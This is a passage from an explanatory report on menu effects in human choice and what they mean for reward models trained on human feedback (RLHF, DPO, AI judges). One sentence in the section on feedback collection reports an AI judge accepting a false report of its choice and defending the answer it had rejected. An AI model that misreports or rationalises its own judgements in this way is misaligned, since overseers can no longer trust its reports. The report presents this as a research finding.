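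Such inferences can contradict a preference that the person states every time. Suppose she ranks four options as c, b, a, d on one occasion and as d, b, a, c on another. She puts b above a both times, so b is better under P*. Now suppose that whenever she mistakenly reverses two options that are far apart in her true ranking, she also reverses everything between them. Only two true rankings fit both reports, c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c, and both put a above b. If the truth is c, a, b, d, she swapped two neighbours on the first occasion and reversed the whole list on the second.

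The method lets us conclude from only two reports that a is better. Its main weakness is that this conclusion depends entirely on the assumption about big mistakes, which two reports are hardly enough to test. When the data are consistent with several proposed distortions, Rubinstein and Salant keep every ranking that fits at least one of them, which can leave as much uncertainty as P* does.

The models already described in this report work in the same way. Manzini and Mariotti argue that a theory of imperfect choice should rule out some behaviour, so that an observer can test it, and should also identify a preference. Their model offers another explanation of the dieter's choices, in which the two slices form a group, "cake", that eliminates "no cake" from the longer menu. Choices from pairs always reveal preferences in this model, so she prefers no cake to the small slice, as she does in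 the temptation reading, although here she isn't tempted.

In Masatlioglu and colleagues' attention model, an observer can infer a person's preference only when removing an unchosen option changes her choice. Menu effects are therefore the evidence for her preferences. If her choices satisfy WARP, the observer learns nothing about what she likes. She may be following one ranking with full attention, but she may also notice only the option she chooses, and then she would choose it whatever her preferences were. The model can be rejected if the revealed preferences form a cycle, because no fixed ranking with this kind of attention can explain such choices.

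### Using choices between menus

Gul and Pesendorfer's method, in which the dieter chooses between menus beforehand, provides further evidence. If the dieter would give something up in the morning to have the large slice removed from the evening's menu, the observer has a reason to favour the temptation reading, because she would have no wish to remove a slice that merely informed her about portions.

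These choices also reveal how hard people find it to resist temptation, which can matter a great deal for policy. Toussaert gives the example of a ban on smoking in public places. An analyst who counted failed attempts to quit, and multiplied them by the resulting loss of health and income, would leave out former smokers who never relapse but struggle not to. If they would rather not have to resist, the ban benefits them even though it doesn't change their behavior.

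The method requires the dieter to predict her own behaviour correctly. In the formal theory, if adding an option makes a menu more valuable to her, she must later choose that option from the menu. A naive dieter violates this condition because she values having "no cake" on the menu, expecting to refuse the slice, but then eats it. Her morning choices reveal how much self-control she thinks she has, but the observer has to watch her at dinner to find out whether she is right.

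Even accurate predictions don't settle whether the morning judgement should count for more than the evening one. Bernheim and Rangel consider someone who plans one thing in advance and wants another when the time comes. Some people would say that her earlier choice is wiser because temptation is absent, and others that she can appreciate the reward properly only in the moment. Asking her which choice should count doesn't help, because she would have to answer in advance, at the same distance from the reward as when she made her plan. An observer could then ask which of her answers should count, and so on without end. Gul and Pesendorfer's "commitment utility" is therefore a good name for what she wants to commit to, but calling it her welfare is a further step.

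### The objection that there is no inner preference

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden challenged the whole project of inferring underlying preferences from menu-dependent choices in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that many behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a psychological shell that distorts what she does. On this view, the economist's job is to remove the distortions and recover what the inner agent wants. Infante and colleagues reply that psychologists have not found such an agent, and they see no reason why someone who reasoned perfectly would have preferences that never depend on context.

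Suppose the dieter knows all about portions, notices every option and has no trouble with self-control. She might still want a small slice only when there is also a large one, and she would be making no error of logic or fact. An observer who insists that her preference on one of the two menus must be a distortion is assuming that she has a single ranking, when he was supposed to find out whether she does.

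Rubinstein and Salant state the assumption openly, but testing their distortion functions doesn't test it, because an observer can always try another function when the data refute one. This objection applies much less to P*, because Bernheim and Rangel define welfare in terms of choice and don't claim that choices reflect anything deeper. If Infante and colleagues are right about the dieter, leaving none and small unranked describes her correctly, rather than reflecting a lack of information about her.

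Some errors are also easy to identify without assuming an inner agent. Bernheim and Rangel mention American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road and are hit by cars coming from the right. To identify the error, we need only know that the visitor did not see the car and would have waited if he had. The same is true of the shopper who never finds the muesli. The objection is much stronger against the temptation reading, where the person knows exactly what she is eating and someone has to decide which of her attitudes to the cake is really hers.

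### Behaviour and planning

Even if the inner preference exists, behaviour alone cannot identify it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this for inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system infers what people want from what they do. The paper models a person as a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. All the person's biases and weaknesses are part of the planner. An explanation of the person's behaviour π is any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

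Even if the observer already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, any reward function fits her behaviour, because some planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward. An assistant that acts on a wrong guess about her reward function can do great harm. Whatever the assistant does, it falls short of the best outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall under some reward function compatible with everything it has seen.

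One would expect a preference for simple explanations to solve this, as it does for many problems of this form. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. Three absurd explanations of the dieter then do very well:

- She wants nothing, and her planner simply produces the choices she makes.
- She is perfectly rational, and her reward is 1 for whatever she chooses from each menu and 0 for everything else.
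- She is perfectly self-defeating. Her reward is −1 for whatever she chooses and 0 for everything else, and she always picks the worst.

Any explanation of her behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each of the absurd explanations consists of that description plus a few lines of code, so they are among the simplest possible.

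We also can't use simplicity to tell a sensible explanation from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the reward in the pair (p, R) and replace p with a planner that reverses the sign again before doing what p does, the behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer. So the explanation that a dieter wants to be healthy and mostly succeeds is about as simple as the explanation that the dieter wants to be ill and mostly fails.

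The proofs depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as picking the largest number from a list, have short programs. They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable explanation would have to state the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine, and people disagree about what counts as a bias.

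Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not rule out the absurd explanations, though they don't suggest that anyone should believe them. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few will be enough.

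One proposal is to assume that people are roughly rational and let the system learn how they depart from rationality. Another is to train it first on tasks where the experimenter already knows the reward. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried both with simulated people in 2019. Learning the planner gave better results than assuming the wrong bias, but it required an approximate planner, and the approximation lost more accuracy than the learning gained. Both proposals add normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann called for, so they are consistent with their result.

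A different response is to look at how the person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a very strong hand against a very confident opponent, Bob. She calls his bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he will win. She takes different steps to reach the same action in each case, so an observer who could read those steps could tell what she wants. To read them in a human brain, the observer would first have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

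### Data that narrow the possibilities

Caplin (2016) writes in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that standard choice data conflate utilities and perceptions, so economists need richer data. In the dieter's case, a few extra observations would help a great deal. The table shows her choice from the shorter menu and then from the longer one, after each kind of help.

| | Large slice tempts her | Large slice informs her | Large slice changes what she notices |
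|---|---|---|---|
| No help | none, small | none, small | none, small |
| Told in advance what a normal portion is | none, small | small, small | none, small |
| Reminded of every option | none, small | none, small | the same from both |
| Would she pay to have the large slice removed? | yes | no | no |

The most basic requirement is varied menus, because an observer who never changes the menu can't see a menu effect or apply any of these methods. Choices from pairs alone are not enough for P*, the attention model or Manzini and Mariotti's model. But the first row shows that more menus won't distinguish explanations that predict the same choices. To distinguish those, the observer has to change what the chooser knows or notices while keeping the menu the same.

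Choices between menus do most to identify temptation, and they also tell the dieter apart from Sen's polite guest.

People's reports can help reveal what they believed and noticed. The dieter can say whether she noticed the small slice, or how large she thought a normal portion was, and Toussaert's participants could say whether they expected to read the story. Reports of preferences can contain errors, as choices can, so inferring preferences from them requires a model of those errors. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a voter who ranks three parties as Left, Centre, Right on one occasion and as Centre, Right, Left on another. If her errors only swap parties that are next to each other in her true ranking, the first report shows that she prefers Left to Right and the second that she prefers Centre to Left, so her true ranking is Centre, Left, Right. Reports of feelings are an imperfect substitute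 for choices, since Bernheim and colleagues find that happiness and satisfaction are not sufficient measures of welfare.

Response times are the hardest to interpret alone. If the dieter hesitates before refusing the small slice, she may be resisting temptation, or she may be nearly indifferent between her options. Response times are more useful when combined with another measure, such as the payments for commitment in Roy-Chowdhury's envelope experiment. Some economists also record what a person would choose at each moment if she had to decide right then, which can show when she first noticed an option.

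In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a person's report or pause is also behaviour, and a planner could produce it regardless of her preferences. It becomes evidence about those preferences only if the observer assumes, for example, that people usually know what they noticed and report it truthfully. This assumption is much weaker than assuming that people always choose what is best for them, and an observer can check it in cases where he knows what was in front of them.

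## The axiom in reward models trained on human feedback

Chatbot developers, like the dieter's observer, have to work out what people want from what they choose. Their usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators read a prompt and two answers written by a language model, and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a reward model on these choices, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

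### From choices to a trained model

The reward model gives each answer y a score r(y). Training assumes that an annotator who sees the menu A picks y with probability

P(y, A) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(z)), summing over every z in A.

This is the logit model with rewards in place of utilities. The developer adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −ln P(y, A) over the choices in the data. A choice with a predicted probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to this sum, and one with a predicted probability of 0.1 adds 2.30.

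Fitting the reward model assumes the logit rule without testing it. Because the model scores each answer separately, its predictions follow the constant-ratio rule even if the annotators' choices do not.

In the next stage, the developer trains the language model to earn a high average reward without drifting far from its original behaviour. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model writes y, π(y) the probability that the new one does, and τ the strength of the penalty for drifting. The best solution is

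π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular shortcut that needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the last formula to give r(y) = τ · ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + τ · ln Z. The developer puts this expression into the logit formula, where the Z term cancels because it is the same for every answer to the prompt. Only the language model's own probabilities remain, so the developer can train it directly on the annotators' choices. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proves that DPO and the two-stage method have the same optimal language model whenever a best-fitting reward function exists, so DPO inherits the constant-ratio rule.

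### A third answer that reverses the result

Xu and colleagues show how badly RLHF can go wrong under this assumption. In their example, 60% of people like answers of type 1 and 40% like answers of type 2. Everyone is indifferent between answers of the same type, so a person who sees two answers of her preferred type picks one at random.

| Menu | Each type-1 answer | Type-2 answer | Fitted reward favours |
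|---|---|---|---|
| One answer of each type | 60% | 40% | type 1, by ln(3/2) = 0.41 |
| Two of type 1, one of type 2 | 30% | 40% | type 2, by ln(4/3) = 0.29 |

On the longer menu, the majority's choices split between two answers, which get shares of 0.3 each, while the type-2 answer gets 0.4. To reproduce these shares, the reward model has to give the type-2 answer the highest score. A language model trained on that score will learn to write type-2 answers, which most people don't want.

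Xu and colleagues also derive a general condition for this failure. Suppose the original language model writes the answers on each menu, a fraction ζ of its answers are of type 1, and each menu has n answers, where n is at least three. With enough data, training eliminates type-1 answers if the share of people who prefer them is below

(ζ − ζⁿ) / (1 − ζⁿ − (1 − ζ)ⁿ).

The threshold is the average proportion of type-1 answers on menus that contain both types. If 80% of the original model's answers are of type 1 and menus have four answers, the threshold is 66%, so type 1 disappears even if 65% of people prefer it. For menus of two, the threshold is exactly one half, so the majority wins. The failure is most likely when the original model already writes mostly what people like, because the popular answers then compete with one another.

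Nobody in this example has a menu effect, because each person's preference between the types is the same on every menu. Regularity also holds, since adding a second type-1 answer lowers the first one's share from 60% to 30%. The constant-ratio rule fails because the population is mixed, as with the red and blue buses.

To test whether this happens with a real reward model, Xu and colleagues used the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" They collected answers from GPT-3.5, which tended to be concise, and from GPT-4, which tended to be more informative. In one training set, each of the 800 queries had one answer from each model, and in the other, each query had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. The researchers told it to prefer concise answers 30% of the time and informative ones 70% of the time, and it chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of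 the time in both formats.

The reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases and almost always scored GPT-4's answer higher. The model trained on menus of four picked the preferred answer in less than 50% of cases and tended to score GPT-3.5's answer higher. The constant-ratio rule predicts this reversal, because if three GPT-4 answers share 70% of the choices, each gets about 23%, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer.

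The experiment shows that the error still occurs in a neural network trained on real text, but it does not measure how common the error is. Xu and colleagues report results for one prompt, though they say that others gave similar results. They used no human annotators, and they built the mixture of tastes into the simulation. The two standard methods, DPO and a reward model followed by training, did not fail when queries had only two answers.

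Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert a choice from a longer menu into several pairwise choices, but warn that this may have other flaws. The simplest conversion, which counts the chosen answer as beating each of the others, doesn't help in their example. Of 100 people choosing from the menu of three, the 40 who pick the type-2 answer produce 80 wins for it over type 1, while the other 60 produce 60 wins for type 1 over type 2. The fitted gap is again ln(4/3) in favour of type 2. If people rank all three answers instead, each person produces two wins for their preferred type. The totals are then 120 to 80 in favour of type 1, which is the correct ratio of three to two.

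### Many versions of one option

Some less common training methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, for example, aims to make a language model write each kind of answer as often as people prefer it. It treats the model's probability of writing an answer as that answer's strength in the constant-ratio formula. When 60% of people choose one idea over another, the method makes each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second. If the first idea has 10 possible wordings and the second has 100, the model expresses the first idea 15 times for every 100 times it expresses the second, or 13% of the time instead of 60%. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because longer messages usually have more possible wordings.

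Robots that learn from human demonstrations can make a similar mistake. A common approach treats a demonstration as a logit choice among all the movements the person could have made. Suppose a person guides a robot arm past a vase, and she goes left half of the time and right the other half. If the robot's list of movements has one path on the left and nine nearly identical paths on the right, the logit model can fit her behaviour only by making the left path's reward higher than each of the others by ln 9, or about 2.2. The robot then infers a preference she doesn't have, because of how its designers listed the paths. *LESS is More* (Bobu et al., 2020) addresses this problem with a model in which similar movements affect the prediction together rather than separately.

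### What pairs cannot show

A developer who collects only pairwise comparisons avoids the failure that occurs with three answers, but she also can't detect it. Under the constant-ratio rule, the odds of choosing one option over another are the same on every menu that contains both. Two different two-option menus never contain the same pair, so pairwise data can never violate the rule.

In an example from Xu and colleagues, a chatbot guesses a person's favourite pet, and the possible answers are "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose a developer finds that people divide equally on every pair. One explanation is a logit model in which all three answers are equally good. Another is that half of the people like dogs, while the other half like cats and don't care which word the chatbot uses. When all three answers are available, each would get a third of the choices under the first explanation, while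 "dog" would get half and the others a quarter each under the second. No number of pairwise comparisons could distinguish the two explanations. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues prove that pairwise comparisons cannot in general identify how people's preferences for different options are correlated, but that choices of the best of three can.

Pairwise choices can still test another consequence of the logit model, the product rule. If the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C, they must be 6 to 1 for A over C. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this with 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes that were not ties, whereas their results against other models implied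 60.3%. Across pairs of versions of the same model, the log-odds were on average 1.37 times as large as the Bradley–Terry scores implied, which would turn a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%.

Similar models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so a vote between them may depend on the few details in which they differ. If one is better on those details, it wins more consistently than its overall score suggests. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge another possible cause, that voters disagree about qualities that related models share. Either way, a single score for each model does not fit the votes. Correcting for relatedness leaves the Arena's ranking almost unchanged, because most votes are between unrelated models.

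The effect could matter more for reward models, which often learn from two answers that the same language model wrote to the same prompt. In human comparisons of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs written by the same model, but the effect was not clear in the training portion of the data alone. They leave open how much the effect matters for reward models.

### Disagreement among annotators

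Xu and colleagues' example has only two kinds of answer, so pairs are enough to identify what the majority wants. With three kinds, a reward model trained on pairs can rank two answers against the majority's wishes. This follows from a theorem that Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). The theorem is about hidden context, their term for anything that influences an annotator's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. The most obvious example is the annotator's identity.

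The theorem says that the fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda count, which here means the average probability that an answer beats each of the others in a pairwise comparison. It assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score, and equally frequent comparisons of every pair. When the fit is best, the total number of wins that the model predicts for each answer equals the number it actually has. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted chance against every opponent, and so a higher predicted total. Its actual total must therefore be higher too. (Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking stays the same if the developer adds the usual penalty on large scores.)

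Under the Borda count, an irrelevant option can reverse the order of two others. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. All the annotators prefer B to C.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 120 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 140 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 40 |

A receives the higher reward if the developer collects only comparisons of A and B, but B does if she also collects comparisons with C. The best-fitting scores then put B about 0.3 above A, so the reward model predicts that 58% of annotators will choose B over A, when only 40% do. C acts like a decoy, since everyone thinks it is worse than B and adding it raises B above A.

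But this menu effect is in the fitted rewards, not in any annotator's choices. Each annotator has one complete ranking and follows it on every pair. If they all saw the three answers together, 60% would choose A, the same share as when C is missing. The reversal is therefore not evidence that the annotators are susceptible to decoys, and redesigning the annotation screen would not prevent it.

The proof uses only the proportion of wins in each pair, so it doesn't depend on why the choices disagree. It would also apply to a single annotator whose choices from pairs form a cycle, as some people's choices among hypothetical spouses did. A developer who looks only at the fitted rewards can't tell such an annotator from a mixed population. To tell them apart, she has to record who made each choice and ask the same people about several overlapping pairs.

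When people disagree, comparisons also hide how strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Suppose information about a grant for low-income students is worth 10 units to the 20% who qualify and annoys everyone else by 1 unit. Including it is worth 1.2 units on average, but 80% of comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities. They also show that if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer, the fitted rewards do rank answers by average utility, under mild conditions on the variation.

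### Current training data

Bakshi and colleagues reported in 2026 that the Bradley–Terry model still underlies most reward models used to train chatbots from human feedback. Some of the answer pairs contain two answers from the same language model, while others contain answers from different models.

Developers and researchers also use longer menus. Xu and colleagues mention annotators who choose from a list or rank it. They also mention products that suggest several replies to a customer-service worker. She sends one or writes her own, and her choice becomes training data. If three suggestions are nearly the same, fitting the logit model to her choice can produce the reversal in Xu and colleagues' example. In some data, language models replace human annotators as judges, as GPT-4 did in the Oppenheimer experiment.

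With longer menus, seeing a third answer might also change an individual annotator's choice between the other two, as adding a decoy changed people's choices between two beers. The mixed populations above don't involve this effect.

### Menu effects in human annotators

There is little evidence about individual annotators. Bakshi and colleagues examined PRISM, a data set in which 1,396 people rated two to four chatbot answers on one screen. The similarity effect was clear for only one pair of models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1. That test pooled many people, so differences between people with fixed tastes could have produced the result.

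That test did not include a dominated decoy, which would be more informative about individuals. The consumer experiments give reasons both to expect an attraction effect among annotators and to doubt it. The effect is hard to find when people can't see that one option dominates another, and two chatbot answers rarely differ on just two easily compared attributes. But an annotator could easily see the dominance if one answer were a copy of another with an obvious mistake added.

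Anyone running such an experiment has to allow for annotators who give different answers to the same question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data and found that the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. These changes have nothing to do with menus, but they could look like menu effects in a comparison between one group that saw pairs and another that saw triples. The remedy, which the beer experiment lacked, is to show each annotator the same pair more than once and measure how often she switches.

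How an experimenter asks for feedback can also matter. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tests human annotators and AI judges for choice blindness, in which a person accepts a false report of what she chose and then defends it. In a pilot, the language model DeepSeek-V3 detected 99 of 100 false reports. In one illustrative case where its first preference was weak, it accepted the report and justified the answer it had rejected. The available answers stayed the same throughout, so this is not a menu effect either.

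### Menu effects in AI judges

A language model that reads all the answers in one prompt and picks the best can have a menu effect, but a reward model that scores answers one at a time can't, because it never receives the other answers as input.

Hiring decisions provide some evidence of this. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose among job candidates and found an attraction effect in both. The effect depended on the decoy's qualifications, as it does with people. A wider range of candidates worked as decoys for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 showed no attraction effect in an initial test with mechanical engineers. It also showed a strong compromise effect. Both models are now old, and choosing candidates by their listed qualifications is closer to the beer experiment than to judging essays or explanations.

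Bakshi and colleagues tested more recent models on the task that matters for training. Four language models from different developers, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, chose among answers to 200 prompts from the Arena. Each three-answer menu contained an answer, an unrelated rival and a third option. The third option came either from a sibling of the model that wrote the first answer or from an unrelated model of similar strength, and the researchers compared the judges' choices in the two cases.

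When choices were pooled over all the prompts, adding the sibling's answer raised the odds of choosing the rival over the first answer by about 10%. This is a similarity effect, but much of it may come from the pooling. Related models tend to do well on the same prompts, so pooling prompts can produce the effect in the same way as pooling people with different tastes. When Bakshi and colleagues compared odds within each prompt, the average increase was only 3%, and the uncertainty range included zero. Two of the four judges still showed a clear effect of about 13%.

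Those two judges break the constant-ratio rule even when the prompt and answers are fixed. This doesn't necessarily mean they violate regularity, because a judge that ranked the answers slightly differently on each run, and then followed that ranking, could produce the same effect. The experiment tested near-copies rather than dominated decoys, so it doesn't show whether the attraction effect in the hiring study carries over to judging answers.

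Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, studied Jev, a model that classifies texts, such as customers' questions to a bank, by giving a probability to each category on a list. In almost 300,000 calls, they found that every kind of option they added changed the odds between the right answer and the strongest wrong one. Options similar to that wrong answer took probability from it, which is again a similarity effect rather than an attraction effect.

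Their results also show a drawback of satisfying the constant-ratio rule. When they added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, Jev's probability for the right answer barely changed, falling from 66% to 64%, whereas the rule would have required a fall to about 49%. A second model, which scored each option separately and so nearly satisfied the rule, shifted much of its probability from the right answer to the paraphrase. Jev's dependence on the menu was an advantage here because rewording a wrong answer gives no reason to doubt the right one.

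Rajput and colleagues could remove the dependence by asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option, but Jev then chose correctly 8.7 percentage points less often than when it saw the whole list. Classification has a correct answer, unlike most comparisons of chatbot replies, so the loss may be larger or smaller for AI judges. Still, a developer who has a judge score answers one at a time to make the scores independent of the menu should check whether the judge becomes less accurate.

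## When a model of human values should assume the axiom

A designer who wants to learn what people value can replace the logit model with one that lets choices depend on the menu, and estimate how they depend on it. Whether this flexibility is worth its drawbacks depends partly on what she wants the model for.

### Attribute weights that shift with the menu

In the usual logit model with attributes, an option's utility is a weighted sum of its scores, and the weights are the same on every menu. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, let the weights move with the menu's average. In their linear context logit, an option with scores x, on a menu with average scores m, has the utility

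(θ + Am) · x.

Here θ is a list of basic weights, and A is a table that shows how much each attribute's average changes the weight of every attribute, including its own. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching score and adding the results. The utilities then go into the logit formula. If every number in A is zero, the model is the ordinary logit.

Tomlinson and Benson illustrate the model with restaurants, scored relative to the average restaurant:

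| | Price | Speed | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger Express | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Steak Deluxe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Château Caviar | 1 | −3 | 2 |

When the menu's average price is zero, a diner gives price a weight of −1 and speed and wine a weight of 1 each. Each one-unit rise in the average price lowers the weight on speed by 1 and raises the weight on wine by 1. If only the burger and steak restaurants are open, burger has a utility of 2 and steak has a utility of 0, so the odds of burger against steak are about 7.4 to 1. If Château Caviar opens too, the average price rises to 1/3, which changes the weight on speed to 2/3 and the weight on wine to 4/3. Burger's utility is then 1 and steak's is 1/3, and the odds fall to 1.9 to 1.

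The model can break regularity as well. Suppose the options are A = (6, 4) and B = (4, 6), and each attribute has a weight of 1 when its average is 5. An attribute's weight falls by 0.3 for each point its average falls. When A and B are the only options, each has a 50% share. Adding the decoy D = (3, 5) lowers the first attribute's weight to 0.8 and raises B's share to 54%.

But no table A can produce all the standard context effects. If (3, 5) helps B and the mirror-image decoy (5, 3) helps A, then a near-copy of A must also help A against B, the reverse of the similarity effect. This may be less of a defect than it seems, because players in the property game who showed stronger attraction tended to show a weaker or reversed similarity effect.

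Tomlinson and Benson designed the model to be easy to fit. The fitting problem is convex, so an algorithm that keeps improving the fit can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. They applied the model to existing data and found, for example, that people picked more expensive hotels when the hotels on offer had high star ratings. They stress that such findings are correlations, since a booking site might show better hotels to customers it expects to spend more. The menu would then reflect customers' tastes without changing them.

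### A cognitive model that a machine can fit

The context logit learns menu effects without a theory of what causes them. De Peuter and colleagues instead start from Howes's model, in which a person has fixed utilities but compares options imperfectly. Choice probabilities are hard to compute under this model because an observer has to average over everything the person might have perceived and, for each perception, work out what she would conclude about the options.

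De Peuter and colleagues replace both calculations with neural networks, which they train on simulated choosers. One network learns to estimate how good each option is, given noisy evidence. The other learns to predict choices from the menu, the person's utility weights and the amount of noise in her comparisons. An observer who has data on real choices can then adjust the weights and the noise until the predictions fit those choices. De Peuter and colleagues also built a hybrid, in which the context logit's shifting weights feed into the cognitive model.

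They compared the models on four sets of human choices. The scores are negative log-likelihoods, the sum of −ln P over choices not used in fitting, so lower is better.

| Data | Options per menu | Bradley–Terry | Context logit | Cognitive model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 3 | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 2 | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 6 | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
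| Property game | 3 | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

(The Bradley–Terry column uses the general logit formula on the longer menus.) The hybrid beat both rivals significantly on hotels, districts and the property game. The context logit won on cars, though its lead over the cognitive model could be due to chance. De Peuter and colleagues suspect they had too few car menus to train their first network well.

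The gains over Bradley–Terry are modest, about 6% at best for hotels and 2% for cars. Experimenters designed the hotel and property menus to produce context effects, so the gains might be smaller on ordinary menus.

The district data need a different explanation. People saw two districts and picked the more compact one, so there was no third option to sway them. But all the models assumed that utility rises in a straight line with each attribute. With a single attribute on which two options score x and y, the context logit puts the log-odds at

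(θ + a(x + y)/2)(x − y) = (θx + ax²/2) − (θy + ay²/2).

The right-hand side is the difference between two fixed utilities, each of which depends only on its own option. The apparent menu effect is therefore just a curved utility function. With several attributes, some of the numbers in A can still capture this curvature, so a better fit on pairs is not evidence that anyone's weights shifted.

### Newer models

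*DeepHalo* (2026) and its contemporaries are designed to be more flexible while remaining interpretable. *DeepHalo* is a neural network that separates the effects of single options on a choice from the effects of combinations, and lets the designer control how complex the combinations may be. When options are labels with no attributes, it can approximate any pattern of menu-dependent choice. This is useful for prediction, but the ability to fit any pattern does not by itself show which parts of a pattern reflect values.

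*Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) gives up less, dropping independence of the menu but keeping transitivity. In its model, a person's ranking can have gaps, and when she must produce a complete list, she picks at random among the lists that respect that ranking. Suppose she prefers B to D and can't compare A with either. When the menu is {A, B}, she puts each first half the time. When D is added, three lists respect her ranking (A, B, D; B, A, D; and B, D, A), and B comes first in two of them. B's chance of coming first rises from a half to two thirds, an attraction effect that violates regularity even though her preferences haven't changed. The job-hunter who couldn't rank Lisbon against Oslo would show the same effect if a worse Lisbon job were added to the list.

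*AllotNet* (2026) addresses disagreement between people. It uses several sets of weights to model judgements about who should receive humanitarian aid, and how much each set counts depends on what is known about the case. A single set fitted to many cultures could describe a rule that no culture holds.

### Assuming the axiom before there is evidence

A designer usually has to choose a model before she knows how her users respond to menus. She could assume the constant-ratio rule at the start and relax it later if the data require it. The case for doing so is that the simpler model needs less data, has identifiable utilities and supports consistent advice. Critics answer that a false assumption distorts the values the system learns and makes it treat the effects of manners, information and the strain of self-control as noise.

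Models that learn menu effects from scratch do need more data. With d attributes, the ordinary logit has d parameters and the context logit has d² + d. For the cars, which have 21 attributes, that means 21 parameters versus 462. Tomlinson and Benson also prove that the context logit's parameters can't be uniquely determined without at least d + 1 menus whose average attribute values differ in enough ways.

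The claim fails for a model that has the right menu effects built in. De Peuter and colleagues simulated interviews with 75 players of the property game from answers the players had already given. They used each model to choose 25 questions for each player, one at a time, and then to predict the player's other answers. The cognitive model and the hybrid predicted better than the rest from the first answer on, and their lead over the context logit was much wider than with plentiful data. Assuming a particular menu effect saves data in the same way as assuming none. It is also just as risky, because a model with attraction built in would predict choices badly for the rectangles that made decoys repel.

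Identifiability is a weaker advantage than it sounds, because it means only that one set of utilities fits the choices if the model is true. If the model is false, that set can be wrong. The context logit is also identifiable, given suitable menus, but its basic weights are easily misread. In the restaurant example, speed and wine have basic weights of 1 each because prices are measured from the average restaurant. If prices were measured from Burger Express instead, the basic weights would be 2 for speed and 0 for wine, and every prediction would be the same. The basic weights θ therefore describe the diner's values on whichever menu the designer has chosen to call neutral, not her values free of context.

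A system that gives each option a single score won't recommend x over y on one menu and y over x on the next, which protects a user who follows its advice from the money pump. The designer can get this consistency without assuming that human choices satisfy the axiom. De Peuter and colleagues' cognitive model predicts that a person's choices will vary with the menu, and infers one fixed utility function from them. Advice based on that function is as consistent as advice from a logit model.

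If a model wrongly assumes the axiom, the error in its learned values depends on where the menus come from. Suppose someone likes A and B equally but, when a decoy D is on the menu, picks A 40% of the time and B 58%. If a shop always stocks D, a logit model fitted to its sales will put B above A by ln(58/40), or 0.37. If half of the menus contain D and the other half contain a decoy that favors A equally strongly, the two errors cancel and the model correctly rates A and B as equal. Designers can arrange this if they compose the menus themselves, but not if they learn from sales, clicks or suggested replies. Sellers also have reasons to use decoys that favor one product.

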